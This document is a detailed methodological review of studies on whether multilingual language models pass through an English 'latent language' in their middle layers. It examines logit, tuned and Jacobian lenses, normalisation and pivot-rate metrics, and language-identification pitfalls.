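Wendler and colleagues acknowledge the failure. Besides accepting synonyms, they suggest having human experts write the sentences instead of GPT-4. In the Estonian translation task, the model succeeded less often than in the main languages, but Estonian did replace English in the final layers. That task is therefore much better evidence that the model goes through an English phase before producing Estonian.

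Failures can distort an average even when the model often succeeds. Suppose the model answers 20 of 100 prompts correctly, and English peaks at 0.2 on those prompts and at 0.7 on the other 80. The average curve then peaks at 0.6 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), which looks like a strong English phase even though English was weak on the prompts the model answered correctly.

Researchers should report accuracy for each task, language and model, and plot correct and incorrect prompts separately. The average final probability cannot replace accuracy, because an average of 0.5 could mean that the model gave the right word a probability of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, or 0.5 on all of them.

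Discarding the failures can also bias the result, because the remaining words are those the model handles best, and it may depend less on English for them. If English is strong both with and without the failures, neither the failures nor the selection of easy words can explain it.

### Copying, cloze and translation in three models

Bayazit and colleagues ran the three tasks on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, scoring each word by its start tokens. The copying and cloze tasks each used 414 prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Russian, English and French. The translation task had nine target languages, none of them English.

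The models differ greatly in how well they handle languages other than English. On INCLUDE, a set of questions in 44 language groups, Apertus scored 53.1%, Aya-23 40.1% and Llama-2 27.7%. Llama-2 scored barely higher than GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, which scored 26.2%.

The language signal was weak in early layers and clearest in late ones for all three models and all three tasks. It was sharpest in the copying task. The cloze task produced lower peaks, more competing languages and a wider spread of probability, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to the model having to retrieve a concept and put it into words.

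That explanation is reasonable, but a wide spread in the cloze task does not show that the model mixes languages. The spread could also come from wrong answers, blanks that more than one word fits, or the smaller number of examples. Bayazit and colleagues average over prompts and describe no filter for wrong answers. Such filtering matters most for a model as weak as Llama-2.

The main translation comparison excluded English as a source and target language but kept it as a candidate language. This is a good control because any English that appears cannot be caused by English words in the prompt. English still competed strongly in Llama-2. In Apertus, where English was weakest, the target language also rose earlier and led more consistently in the later layers.

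Bayazit and colleagues did not remove words that share a prefix with their English translation, so their results for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Chinese are more reliable than those for French or Spanish.

### English equivalents in freely written sentences

Prompts made of word lists and quotation marks are artificial, and Wendler and colleagues call their own tasks toy-like. Schut and colleagues had models write sentences instead. They tested Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B and Mixtral-8x22B in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

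Their dataset, LLM-Insight, contains 72 target words, each with ten prompts and ten complete sentences in each of these languages and in English. GPT-4o wrote the texts, and native speakers reviewed and corrected them. The prompts are deliberately open. For example, "She took a" can continue with "bus" or "walk". Schut and colleagues considered "He went to the bank to withdraw" a poor prompt because only "money" fits, but the earlier tasks require prompts with one obvious answer.

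For each word a model wrote, the researchers collected the English words that the logit lens returned across the layers. GPT-4o then picked the closest match and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). If the grade was 4 or 5, the researchers counted the model's word as having gone through English. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens returned English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" or "le". In general, English equivalents appeared often for nouns and verbs. They appeared for 71% of all Mandarin words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama-3.1 and 41% in Aya-23.

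These percentages measure something different from the curves in the word tasks. An English word counts if it comes first in any one layer, even if the target language leads in all the others, and dozens of layers give many chances for a match. The instructions to GPT-4o include an example in which "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" (on which). This is sensible in the example sentence but shows that the criterion is generous. Grading each word against the list from another position in the same sentence would show how many matches arise by chance.

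Schut and colleagues separately mark words spelled the same in both languages in their results, but they highlight "fruit" in a Dutch sentence as an English choice, although it is also the Dutch word.

### What the results say about grammatical words

Schut and colleagues found that English prepositions, determiners and conjunctions are rare in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, but they do not extend this result to Gemma 2 and Mixtral. The result also does not cover every grammatical word. In their Dutch example from Llama-3.1, English "they" appears for a pronoun, while English "and" does not appear for the conjunction "en".

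They go further and conclude that grammatical words are processed in the language of the prompt. The missing English equivalents are weak evidence for this, because they looked only at the top token in each layer and would have missed an English "and" ranked just below "en". Many grammatical words also lack a single English equivalent. The French "du", for example, can mean "of the" or "some". And a model can often predict a grammatical word from the words just before it, much as it can copy a word in the repetition task, so it may not need a shared concept.

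Qian and Scherrer did find English function words in the middle layers, but they studied other models and added up the probabilities of many words instead of looking only at the most probable one. The two results are compatible if English function words are often probable as a group but each is rarely the most probable word. Adding up the probabilities of the same function words on sentences from LLM-Insight would test this.

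In the Dutch example, the English word "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the corresponding Dutch verb, "kweken". Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan words ahead in English. If so, checking only the position where a word is written would miss some of the English, and an English word found in a middle layer might belong to a later part of the sentence.

### English after the end of a sentence

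Natural text creates another false sign of a pivot. Wu and colleagues noticed that models tend to switch back to their dominant language after a complete sentence. At the end of a Chinese sentence, an English-centred model may assign high probability to English only because it is about to write in English.

Language models can slip into English when a sentence ends. This interfered with an experiment that compared the hidden states of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning. The researchers solved the problem by adding "This represents" after each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent after each Chinese one. The last token then fell in the middle of a new sentence, where a switch is less likely. Other wordings gave similar results. When the researchers later had Llama models continue Spanish and Chinese texts, the models again tended to slip into English. They reduced this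 by stating at the start, in the language of the text, that everything that followed would be in that language.

The last layer helps to tell the two cases apart. If English leads in the middle layers and the target language leads at the end, the pattern is consistent with a pivot. If English still leads in the last layer, the model is predicting English text, and that position should not count as evidence. Schut and colleagues chose not to prevent switches to English because they wanted to observe the models' natural behaviour, so any English words in the generated sentences could have raised their percentages.

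### Which findings depend on the task

The Llama-2 results differ by task as well as by language:

| Language of the answer | Translation | Repetition | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, French, Russian | English first | English first | English first |
| Chinese | English first | Chinese with English or ahead of it | English first |
| Estonian (smallest model only) | English first | Estonian ahead by the middle layers | English, but no correct Estonian answer |

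The English phase seen in translation and cloze tasks also appears with prompts that aren't built from word lists. Wu and colleagues found it in Llama-3 on Chinese Wikipedia text, and Schut and colleagues found English nouns and verbs in the middle layers while models wrote freely. It is fair to conclude that several English-centred models favour English words for meaning in their middle layers, across quite different prompts. For Estonian, the only evidence for this comes from the translation task.

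Aya-23 also showed less English in both settings than models more centred on English, although the two studies used different sizes of Aya-23 and compared it with different models. The subject of the text seems to matter little. Bayazit and colleagues compared questions from the social sciences, the arts and humanities, and the natural sciences and technology, and the curves for a given model and method kept largely the same shape.

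The strength of the English phase depends on the format. With the plain logit lens, Bayazit and colleagues found substantially more English on open-ended questions than in the word tasks. They also changed the reading position and the scoring, so this does not show that natural text makes models use more English. They generated short continuations from the middle layers and had a language classifier label them, instead of following known answers. Other probes gave different results on the same questions.

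To isolate the effect of the task, a study could test the same words in every format, with the same number of examples and the same scoring method. Each word could be the correct answer to a translation prompt, a repetition prompt, a cloze sentence and a natural sentence that stops just before the word. The main comparison would cover the words that the model gets right in all four formats, and the study would report results for the other words separately.

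## Turning probabilities into a claim about language

The logit lens gives probabilities for words, which studies then convert into claims about languages. Suppose that at some layer the English word has a probability of 0.02 and the target-language word 0.005. The English word is four times as probable, yet 97.5% of the probability is on tokens that begin neither word. Whether a study describes this layer as mostly English or as having no clear language depends on how it converts the probabilities.

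### Three layers that all come out as 80% English

The scores for the candidate languages usually add up to less than 1. To turn them into shares, Bayazit and colleagues divide each score by the total for all candidate languages:

q(ℓ) = S(ℓ) ÷ Σ S(ℓ′), summed over all candidate languages ℓ′

This step, normalisation, gives English 0.02 ÷ 0.025 = 80% and the target language 20%. The shares always add up to 1, but they no longer show how much probability the two words had in the first place. The table compares this layer with two others, again with invented numbers and with Chinese as the target:

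| Layer | English score | Chinese score | Probability on neither word | English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.00025 | 0.0000625 | 99.97% | 80% |
| Weak signal | 0.02 | 0.005 | 97.5% | 80% |
| Strong signal | 0.72 | 0.18 | 10% | 80% |

In the no-signal layer, English gets 80% only because "flower" has eight start tokens and 花 has two. In the strong-signal layer, the hidden state clearly represents a flower and favours the English word. A plot of the shares would show no difference between these layers.

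The weak-signal layer is harder to judge. Both scores are 80 times as high as in the no-signal layer, so the lens is detecting some signal. If the extra probability is on "flower" and 花 themselves, English's lead is real. If much of it is on short word beginnings such as "f", subtracting the scores of random words will shrink the lead.

Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the remaining probability as a separate category. The weak-signal layer is then 2% English, 0.5% Chinese and 97.5% neither. Bayazit and colleagues plot the raw scores in their main curves and normalise only when a metric requires it. They also show two entropies above the curves, one for the language shares and one for the whole vocabulary. Readers can then see that the shares mean little at layers where the vocabulary entropy is near its maximum.

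The order of normalising and averaging also matters. Suppose one prompt gives English 0.0002 and Chinese 0.00005, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Normalising each prompt first gives English shares of 80% and 11%, which average 46%. Averaging the raw scores first and then normalising gives English 11%. The first method gives a prompt with almost no signal the same weight as a prompt with a clear signal.

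### What each metric measures

Bayazit and colleagues summarise the shares with four metrics. The task language here is the language of the prompt or, in translation tasks, the source or target language.

| Metric | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ q(ℓ) log q(ℓ) | How widely do the shares spread over the candidates? |
| Dominance | The largest q(ℓ) | How large is the leading language's share? |
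| Pivot rate | Fraction of prompts on which the leading language is not the task language | How often does another language lead? |
| Confident pivot rate | The same, but only if the leading language has a share of at least 0.6 | How often does another language lead clearly? |

Four invented prompts, with French as the task language, show how the metrics differ:

| Prompt | English | French | Spanish | Chinese | Entropy (bits) | Dominance | Pivot |
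|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Confident |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.30 | Yes, not confident |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.90 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.82 | Confident |

Prompts A and C have similar entropy and dominance, even though English leads in A and French leads in C, so neither metric can identify a pivot. The pivot rate for the four prompts is 75%, but this includes prompt B, where English leads by only 0.02, and prompt D, where the pivot is Spanish. The confident pivot rate is 50%, and English is the pivot in only half of those cases.

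Bayazit and colleagues introduced the 0.6 threshold so that small fluctuations would not count as pivots, and they plot pivots to English separately from pivots to other languages. In Apertus-8B, almost all the pivots that one of their probes detected were to languages other than English, so a single combined rate would have been easy to misread.

A high pivot rate can also occur when there is no signal. If every candidate is equally likely to rank first, the task language will not rank first 50% of the time with two candidates, 89% with nine and 95% with 21. With start-token scores, the no-signal layer in the first table would even count as a confident English pivot on every prompt, because 80% is above the threshold. Bayazit and colleagues used the confident rate on sentences without known answers, where set sizes don't affect it, but applying it to single words also requires a minimum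 for the raw scores.

### The candidate list decides which pivots can appear

A study that tracks only English and the target language can't detect a pivot through a third language. Suppose a hidden state gives Japanese a probability of 0.30, Chinese 0.10 and English 0.05 on a prompt with a Chinese answer. If the study compares only English and Chinese, Chinese gets 67% of their combined probability and the layer shows no pivot. If it also includes Japanese, Japanese gets 67% of the total. Zhong and colleagues found that Japanese led in this way in LLM-jp when the answer was Chinese. Their prompts with Japanese answers could not have revealed this, because Japanese was then the target language and its probability would rise anyway.

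Adding candidates also has a drawback, since it can raise the pivot rate and lower the confident pivot rate on the same data. If the scores on a prompt stay the same, a longer list can create a pivot but never remove one, because any language that scored higher than the task language is still on the list. A longer list also shrinks each language's share of the total score. If English scores 0.13 and the task language 0.07, English has 65% of the total and counts as a confident pivot. Adding Spanish with a score of 0.05 reduces English to 52%, which no longer counts as confident.

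Bayazit and colleagues compared lists of nine and 21 languages on sentences translated into all of them. The longer list generally gave lower dominance and higher pivot rates, as they expected, while the curves kept largely the same shape across layers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of list length, because the longer version also added prompts in the 12 extra languages. One of these is Galician, which is easy to confuse with Portuguese and Spanish. Scoring the same prompts with both lists would separate the two effects. The maximum entropy also rises from 3.17 bits for nine languages to 4.39 for 21, so dividing by the maximum makes the values easier to compare.

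### Thirteen candidate languages in Aya-23

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) measured probabilities for 13 languages instead of only English and the target language. It compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese. The models translated single words after five examples. At each layer, the researchers added up the probabilities of all listed synonyms in each language.

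When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages gained probability in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English still had the highest probability in those layers. In Llama-3.1, English led until the final layers and few other languages appeared. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led through most layers even though the source was English.

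Trinley and colleagues suggest that Aya-23 draws on related languages instead of relying on English alone. The Japanese curve is the most interesting evidence for this, but shared characters could also produce it. The paper's sample prompt contains 心脏, Chinese for "heart", and the Japanese 心臓 begins with the same character. The researchers acknowledge that some overlap between Japanese and Chinese tokens probably remains. A good control would plot Japanese words written in katakana, such as ナイフ (knife), separately. Chinese doesn't use this script, so if the Japanese curve still rises for those words, shared characters are not the reason. The high English curve is weak evidence of a pivot because the English word is in the prompt.

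Trinley and colleagues compared the models across 54 translation tasks by calculating the area under each language's curve. They required p < 0.0013 to allow for 39 comparisons. They report that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama-3.1 in eight of the 13 languages, but they name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian.

The area under a curve depends on both how high a language's probability is and how many layers it lasts, so a probability of 0.1 over 16 layers gives the same area (1.6) as 0.8 over two. The area also includes the last layers, where a correct answer should have a high probability. Aya-23 officially supports Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian, and Llama-3.1-8B does not, so some of the differences may show only that Aya-23 translates into these languages better. Including the last layers also affects the finding that a language's area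 changed significantly for 12 of 13 languages when it was the output language, but for only seven when it was the input language. Calculating the area for the middle layers alone would be a better test of latent language.

### What a threshold of 0.1 removes

Trinley and colleagues also applied a threshold of 0.1 "to reduce false matches". In the weak-signal layer, this would remove both scores, so nobody could report 80% English. But it can also remove the evidence they were looking for. If eight languages each have a probability of 0.08, the correct concept has 64% of the total probability, but no language passes the threshold. Since the probabilities of separate tokens can't add up to more than 1, at most ten of the 13 languages could pass at once.

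The threshold can turn a small difference in probability into a large one. If English has 0.12 and Chinese 0.09, English is counted and Chinese is set to zero. The paper does not specify whether the threshold applies to each token or to a language's total. Five synonyms with a probability of 0.04 each would all be set to zero under a token threshold, but their sum of 0.20 would pass a threshold on the total. A token threshold therefore favours languages whose probability is concentrated on one word, which is more likely for English words with their own tokens.

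The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict, because the threshold can hide weak English in Aya-23 as easily as weak Japanese. Repeating the analysis with thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and reporting how many prompts pass each one, would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

### Identifying the language of decoded text

On open-ended text, Bayazit and colleagues generated short continuations from the middle layers, either by taking the most probable token at each step or by drawing five random samples from the most probable tokens. They labelled the continuations with GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, then restricted the labels to the candidate languages and normalised.

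*GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that recognises 1,665 languages, and later versions recognise more than 2,000. Reducing its output to 21 candidates can bring back the first problem with normalisation. If GlotLID gives 0.90 to a language outside the list, 0.04 to English and 0.01 to the task language, and the study drops the first figure and rescales the other two to total 100%, English again ends up with 80%.

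Language identification is less reliable on short text. The survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) describes a comparison of four methods, all of which were substantially less accurate on 25 characters than on 125. In *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017), a classifier given strings of about 15 characters identified the right language family 99.2% of the time but the right language only 93.0% of the time. A classifier is therefore unlikely to confuse English with Chinese, even in a short continuation, but could realistically confuse Spanish with Portuguese.

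Longer text does not always make closely related languages easier to tell apart. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) tested GlotLID on sentences from parliamentary debates. GlotLID recognised only 32% of the Serbian sentences, which were in Latin script, and fewer than 10% of the sentences it labelled Bosnian were Bosnian. The correct labels came from the speakers' countries, so some sentences may fit more than one language. On a set of Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, GlotLID and the researchers' own program never agreed. Fedorova and colleagues point out that high average scores on benchmarks with many languages can hide such failures.

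Language identification programs can also miss English. *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) found that two widely used programs, fastText and langid.py, were particularly poor at recognising English when the input was short. GlotLID uses the fastText method but different training data, so it may not have the same weakness. Researchers can test it on known English text cut to the length of their continuations.

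A small error rate can also create most of the apparent English. Suppose 20 of 1,000 continuations are English and the program recognises all of them, but it also labels 3% of the other 980 as English. That adds 29 false cases, so 59% of the English labels are wrong.

Some decoded text is not in any language. Middle layers may return strings of punctuation, code and unrelated fragments, and a language identification program with no label for such text will still assign it a language. Fedorova and colleagues describe a large web collection in which such text accumulates under particular labels, including Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Its developers discarded labels with a probability below 0.5, but some of the noise remained. Qian and Scherrer used a category called "other" for output in neither of the two languages they expected, which at least makes such cases visible.

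Classifying single tokens is riskier still. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (Ozaki, Hiraoka et al., 2025) used langid.py to label decoded tokens as English, Japanese or Chinese. With only these options, almost any token in Latin letters has to be labelled English, even if it is French, romanised Chinese or computer code. Language coverage affects langid.py's accuracy even on whole short texts. In the tests reported in *LanideNN* (2017), langid.py's accuracy was 91.2% on languages that all the tested programs supported and 56.7% on the full set of 131, many of which langid.py did not support.

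Ozaki and colleagues left out translation between Japanese and Chinese because they couldn't clearly identify the language of the tokens. The same ambiguity can arise whenever a model answers in Japanese. On Japanese questions about geography and culture, their method identified Chinese as the latent language of Gemma 3 in six of ten test conditions. The model's accuracy never exceeded 2% in those six conditions, so the result is weak evidence of a Chinese pivot. Their consistency score is also a weighted average in which a language's overall level of probability cancels out, so a language that never has much probability can still get the highest score.

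*LinguaMap* joins tokens into words before identifying their language, but it takes the most probable token separately at each position. A middle layer that returns "flow" at one position and "eur" at the next would produce "floweur", which is not a word in English or French.

### What an average hides

Mean probability curves can't show whether single hidden states mix languages. Suppose English and Chinese both average 0.4 at a layer. The model might assign 0.4 to each language on every prompt, or it might assign 0.8 to English and nothing to Chinese on half of the prompts and the reverse on the other half. The mean curves are identical, but only the first case is evidence that single hidden states mix the languages. Calculating dominance for each prompt and then averaging separates the cases, because it gives 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

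Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose the probability for each of 100 prompts jumps from 0 to 1 at a single layer, with five prompts jumping at every layer from 41 to 60. The mean rises steadily over those 20 layers, although no prompt has an intermediate value. The slowly rising Chinese curve that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2 could be an average of such jumps. Plotting a sample of individual prompts would show whether it is.

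Grouping languages can hide a pivot in the same way. Of 21 candidate languages, 19 are neither English nor the language of the prompt. If one of those 19 has a share of 0.57 and the rest have nothing, the average for "other languages" is only 0.03. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also show the largest share within each group, which sometimes revealed a single other language ahead of the task language. Even if all 19 shares are noise, the largest will be higher than a typical one, so a study also needs to report whether the same language repeatedly has the largest share.

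Reusing test words makes an average less certain than the number of prompts suggests. If n is the number of prompts, m the number per concept and ρ the correlation between prompts for the same concept, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative is roughly

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Bayazit and colleagues' translation task appears to have 234 prompts per concept. If results for prompts that share a concept have a correlation of 0.1, the task's 16,146 prompts give only as much information as about 660 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is nearly five times as wide as one that treats them all as independent. Results from neighbouring layers on the same prompt are also closely related, so counting ten such layers as ten independent observations would also make the interval too narrow.

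English and target-language scores come from the same prompts, so the best comparison is the difference on each prompt. English can lead consistently even when the two confidence bands overlap. For example, if English is ahead by 0.05 on every word but scores vary widely between words, the bands overlap even though the average difference is certain. Qian and Scherrer used paired differences of this kind to compare their experimental conditions.

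### What to report together

A figure such as "80% English" needs the raw scores, the probability on neither word and the vocabulary entropy beside it. Several other figures also need a companion:

- A pivot rate needs the candidate list, the rate expected by chance and a separate figure for each leading language. A confident pivot rate needs results for more than one threshold.
- The layer at which a language switch begins needs the proportion of prompts that switch. Qian and Scherrer report both, because their typical starting layer is a median over only the prompts that switched.
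- A verdict from language-identification software needs the program's accuracy on text of the same length in the same languages, and the share of continuations it assigned to no candidate.
- A mean curve needs the spread across prompts, the number of different test words and a confidence interval calculated by resampling those words.

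## Choosing the lens or probe that reads the hidden state

Every metric in a latent-language study depends on the tool that reads the hidden state, and different tools can indicate different languages for the same hidden states. Researchers can use the plain logit lens, a fitted lens that transforms the state before decoding it, or a probe that skips the vocabulary and compares the state with states from texts in known languages.

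### Why the raw logit lens can misread a state

The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers would add to the hidden state. Those layers may add much the same vector on every prompt, in which case the final decoding step depends on that vector being present. Suppose the later layers always lower the logit of "the" by 3. Without them, "the" comes out about 20 times (e³) too probable relative to other tokens, whatever the prompt.

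Belrose and colleagues found that the lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They measured it by comparing each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the final layer, over a large sample of text. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The way a model represents information also changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared how the dimensions of the hidden state vary together at each layer, and found that these patterns differ more the farther apart two layers are. The pattern often changes sharply at the final layer, the only one whose states the unembedding matrix received as input during training.

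In some models, a few dimensions of the hidden state have far larger values than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the states from then on. The logit lens scales each state to a standard size, so these large values shrink the others, and the token scores could come out nearly equal even if the state contains plenty of information.

In the first 40 layers of the largest Llama-2 model, the logit lens produces a nearly uniform distribution. The lens finds no word in these layers, but they could still contain English.

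### The tuned lens

The tuned lens transforms the state before the final step:

pⱼ = softmax(U · norm(Aⱼhⱼ + bⱼ))

The vector bⱼ replaces the average of what the later layers would add. The matrix Aⱼ converts layer j's way of representing information into the last layer's. Each layer has one matrix and one vector, which are the same for every prompt.

Belrose and colleagues start from the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as an ordinary logit lens. Over 250 training steps, they adjust Aⱼ and bⱼ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next word, learning facts that the model has not learned does not improve the lens's training score.

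The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. It also transferred well from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on it. Researchers can therefore use the same Aⱼ and bⱼ to compare a base model with its chat version, so that differences in the results don't come from fitting a separate lens to each model.

A latent-language study needs a lens that shows what the intermediate layers represent, not just one that predicts the next token well. A lens that returned 花 from the first layer onward would predict the answer perfectly but reveal nothing about the layers in between.

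### Whether the tuned lens erases an English detour

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because they expected its training to "optimize away" any English detour.

Suppose a middle-layer state again gives "flower" a score of 12 and 花 a score of 9, so the raw lens puts English well ahead. The state also has a component that marks the answer as Chinese, in a direction that hardly affects the raw scores. Llama-2's middle layers have low token energy, so much of their state could consist of such components. Because this component often appears before Chinese tokens in the fitting data, the tuned lens learns to add 5 to the score of every Chinese token when it is present. 花 now scores 14, which makes it about 7 times (e²) as probable as "flower". The English phase disappears from the curve, although the hidden state is the same.

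The tuned lens uses the same map for every prompt, so it can't favour 花 unless the state already contains some evidence that the answer is Chinese. A tuned-lens curve therefore gives information about when the target language becomes available, even if it hides an English word in the same state.

The effect also depends on the text used to fit the lens. If that text is all English, the model's final predictions are nearly all English too, so fitting does little to make the lens use the Chinese component. The tuned lens could then be even more biased towards English than the raw lens. Belrose and colleagues fitted their lens for BLOOM, a multilingual model, on the Pile, which is largely English. Anyone who reuses an existing tuned lens should check the language of its fitting text.

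The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. That evidence comes from the developers of the Jacobian lens, a competing tool, so an independent test would be useful.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It reads a hidden state by its typical effect on what the model goes on to write. To construct it, they take these steps:

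1. They run the model on a text and choose a layer and a token position.
2. They calculate how a tiny change to each dimension of the hidden state there would change each dimension of the final-layer state, at the same position and at all later ones. The resulting table of numbers is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data, which gives one matrix Jⱼ per layer.
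4. They multiply a hidden state by this matrix and apply the usual final step:

pⱼ = softmax(U · norm(Jⱼhⱼ))

This procedure does not train the lens to match the next token, so Wendler and colleagues' objection to the tuned lens does not apply directly. The lens can return words that the model never writes. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the predicted next token. The basic version can only return single tokens, so, like the logit lens, it has difficulty with words that are split into several tokens.

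Averaging over texts creates a new problem for latent-language research because it can make the lens favor the language most common in the fitting text. Suppose one direction in the hidden state represents the idea of a flower in every language. A push along this direction raises the score of "flower" by 10 in English text only, and the score of 花 by 10 in Chinese text only. If 90% of the fitting text is English and 10% is Chinese, the average effect is 9 for "flower" and 1 for 花. After the softmax, "flower" is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as 花, although the direction itself favors neither language. If the proportions were reversed, 花 would lead by the same factor.

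According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, Gurnee and colleagues also got English tokens from the middle layers on a Chinese prompt, and took them as evidence that the model was computing in English there. The flower example shows why this inference is risky if the fitting text is mostly English. Gurnee and colleagues report that their main findings held when they averaged over a different number of texts or counted only effects on the current position, but neither variation tests whether the language of the texts matters.

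### English and Chinese lenses on the same hidden states

*Sparse Readout Prism* tested how the language of the fitting text affects a lens's output. The study fitted one Jacobian lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applied both to the same hidden states at the end of 80 prompts. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens returned "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens returned 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

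To find out how much two lenses differ by chance, the researchers also fitted a second lens for each language on Ministral-3-8B, using 100 different texts. The table shows how often two lenses chose different top tokens. From left to right, the columns are layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 for Ministral and layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 for Qwen.

| Model | Lenses compared | Earliest layer | | | Latest layer |
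|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral | English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese, ridge | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen | English Jacobian and English ridge | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

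On Ministral, switching languages changed the top token on 64 to 100% of prompts, while switching texts within one language changed it on only 1 to 10%. A second English–Chinese pair gave almost the same figures as the first. The particular choice of texts therefore cannot explain the disagreement.

The German comparison excludes cognates and still shows disagreement on 29 to 80% of prompts, so different scripts do not fully explain the disagreement either. The ridge lenses use a linear map fitted by regression and are closely related to the tuned lens, which suggests that the problem is not specific to the Jacobian lens. The last row also shows that even when both lenses use English text, changing the fitting method changes the top token on about half of the prompts or more.

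Two lenses can give different top tokens that are in the same language, so the researchers also found the script that appeared most often across the tested layers for each prompt with each lens. By this measure, 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts came out Latin with one lens and Chinese with the other. They found no such split on control prompts with digits and proper nouns, whose expected token is the same in both languages. So the Chinese-fitted lens produces Chinese characters when the concept has a Chinese word, not for every prompt.

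The language split was less frequent when the researchers used 300 texts per lens instead of 100, although the overall disagreement hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues' recipe uses about 1,000 texts, so the split might become even less frequent at that size. Checking this would be slow, since fitting one lens on 100 texts for Qwen took about 11 hours on one graphics processor. English and Chinese web texts also differ in subject matter. Fitting both lenses on translations of the same texts would separate the effect of language from that of topic.

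These results weaken some lens studies more than others. Wendler and colleagues and Schut and colleagues used the raw logit lens, which has no fitting text, so fitting text cannot have caused their English readings, though other factors may have.

### Shared meaning behind different words

A lens that returns "London" and one that returns 伦敦 disagree about the word but agree about the city. To measure such agreement, the Cambridge researchers broke each row of the unembedding matrix into parts that different tokens can share:

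uₜ = μ + Σ zₜᵢ dᵢ + rₜ

Here uₜ is the row for token t, and μ is the average row. Each dᵢ is a shared direction, called a feature, and zₜᵢ is its weight for this token. The remainder rₜ is the part the features don't capture. For example, words for insects may share one feature, and words for software errors another. If h is the state after the lens transforms it, feature i contributes zₜᵢ(dᵢ · h) to the token's score, so researchers can see which feature contributes most.

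At layer 26 of Qwen, the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses chose different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both choices on 75% of all prompts. Some of this agreement is trivial, because the lenses chose the same token on 49% of prompts. Even if they shared their main feature on all of those, they must also have shared it on at least half of the prompts where their tokens differed. Across all tested layers, the lenses shared their main feature on 44% of differing-token prompts for Qwen and 60 to 61% for Ministral.

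The overlap goes beyond the main feature. For Qwen's differing tokens, the full lists of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, or 0.44 without the main features. Pairs of different concepts scored below 0.10. But in the earliest layer tested on Qwen, the main feature matched on only 26% of prompts, so the lenses' tokens there often differed in meaning as well as language.

The later-layer results fit Wendler and colleagues' idea of concepts that tokens in several languages can express. They do not establish that these concepts are neutral between languages, because the features come from the output vocabulary and a shared feature could still lie closer to English words. The division into features also varies between training runs, so the overlap of the full lists is stronger evidence than a single feature.

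### Identifying a language without decoding words

Bayazit and colleagues used a probe that doesn't need the vocabulary at all. It is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the hidden states of each language as a cloud of points and asks which cloud a new state most probably came from. They built a separate one for each layer:

1. They ran the model on up to 100 training texts in each candidate language and collected the hidden states of the tokens.
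2. They used principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions while keeping 98% of the variation.
3. For each language, they recorded the average position of its states and their spread along each dimension. These numbers define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is densest at its centre.
4. They calculated how dense each cloud is at the position of a new state, treated all languages as equally likely beforehand, and converted the densities into shares:

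q(ℓ) = density of ℓ at h ÷ Σ density of ℓ′ at h, summed over all candidate languages ℓ′

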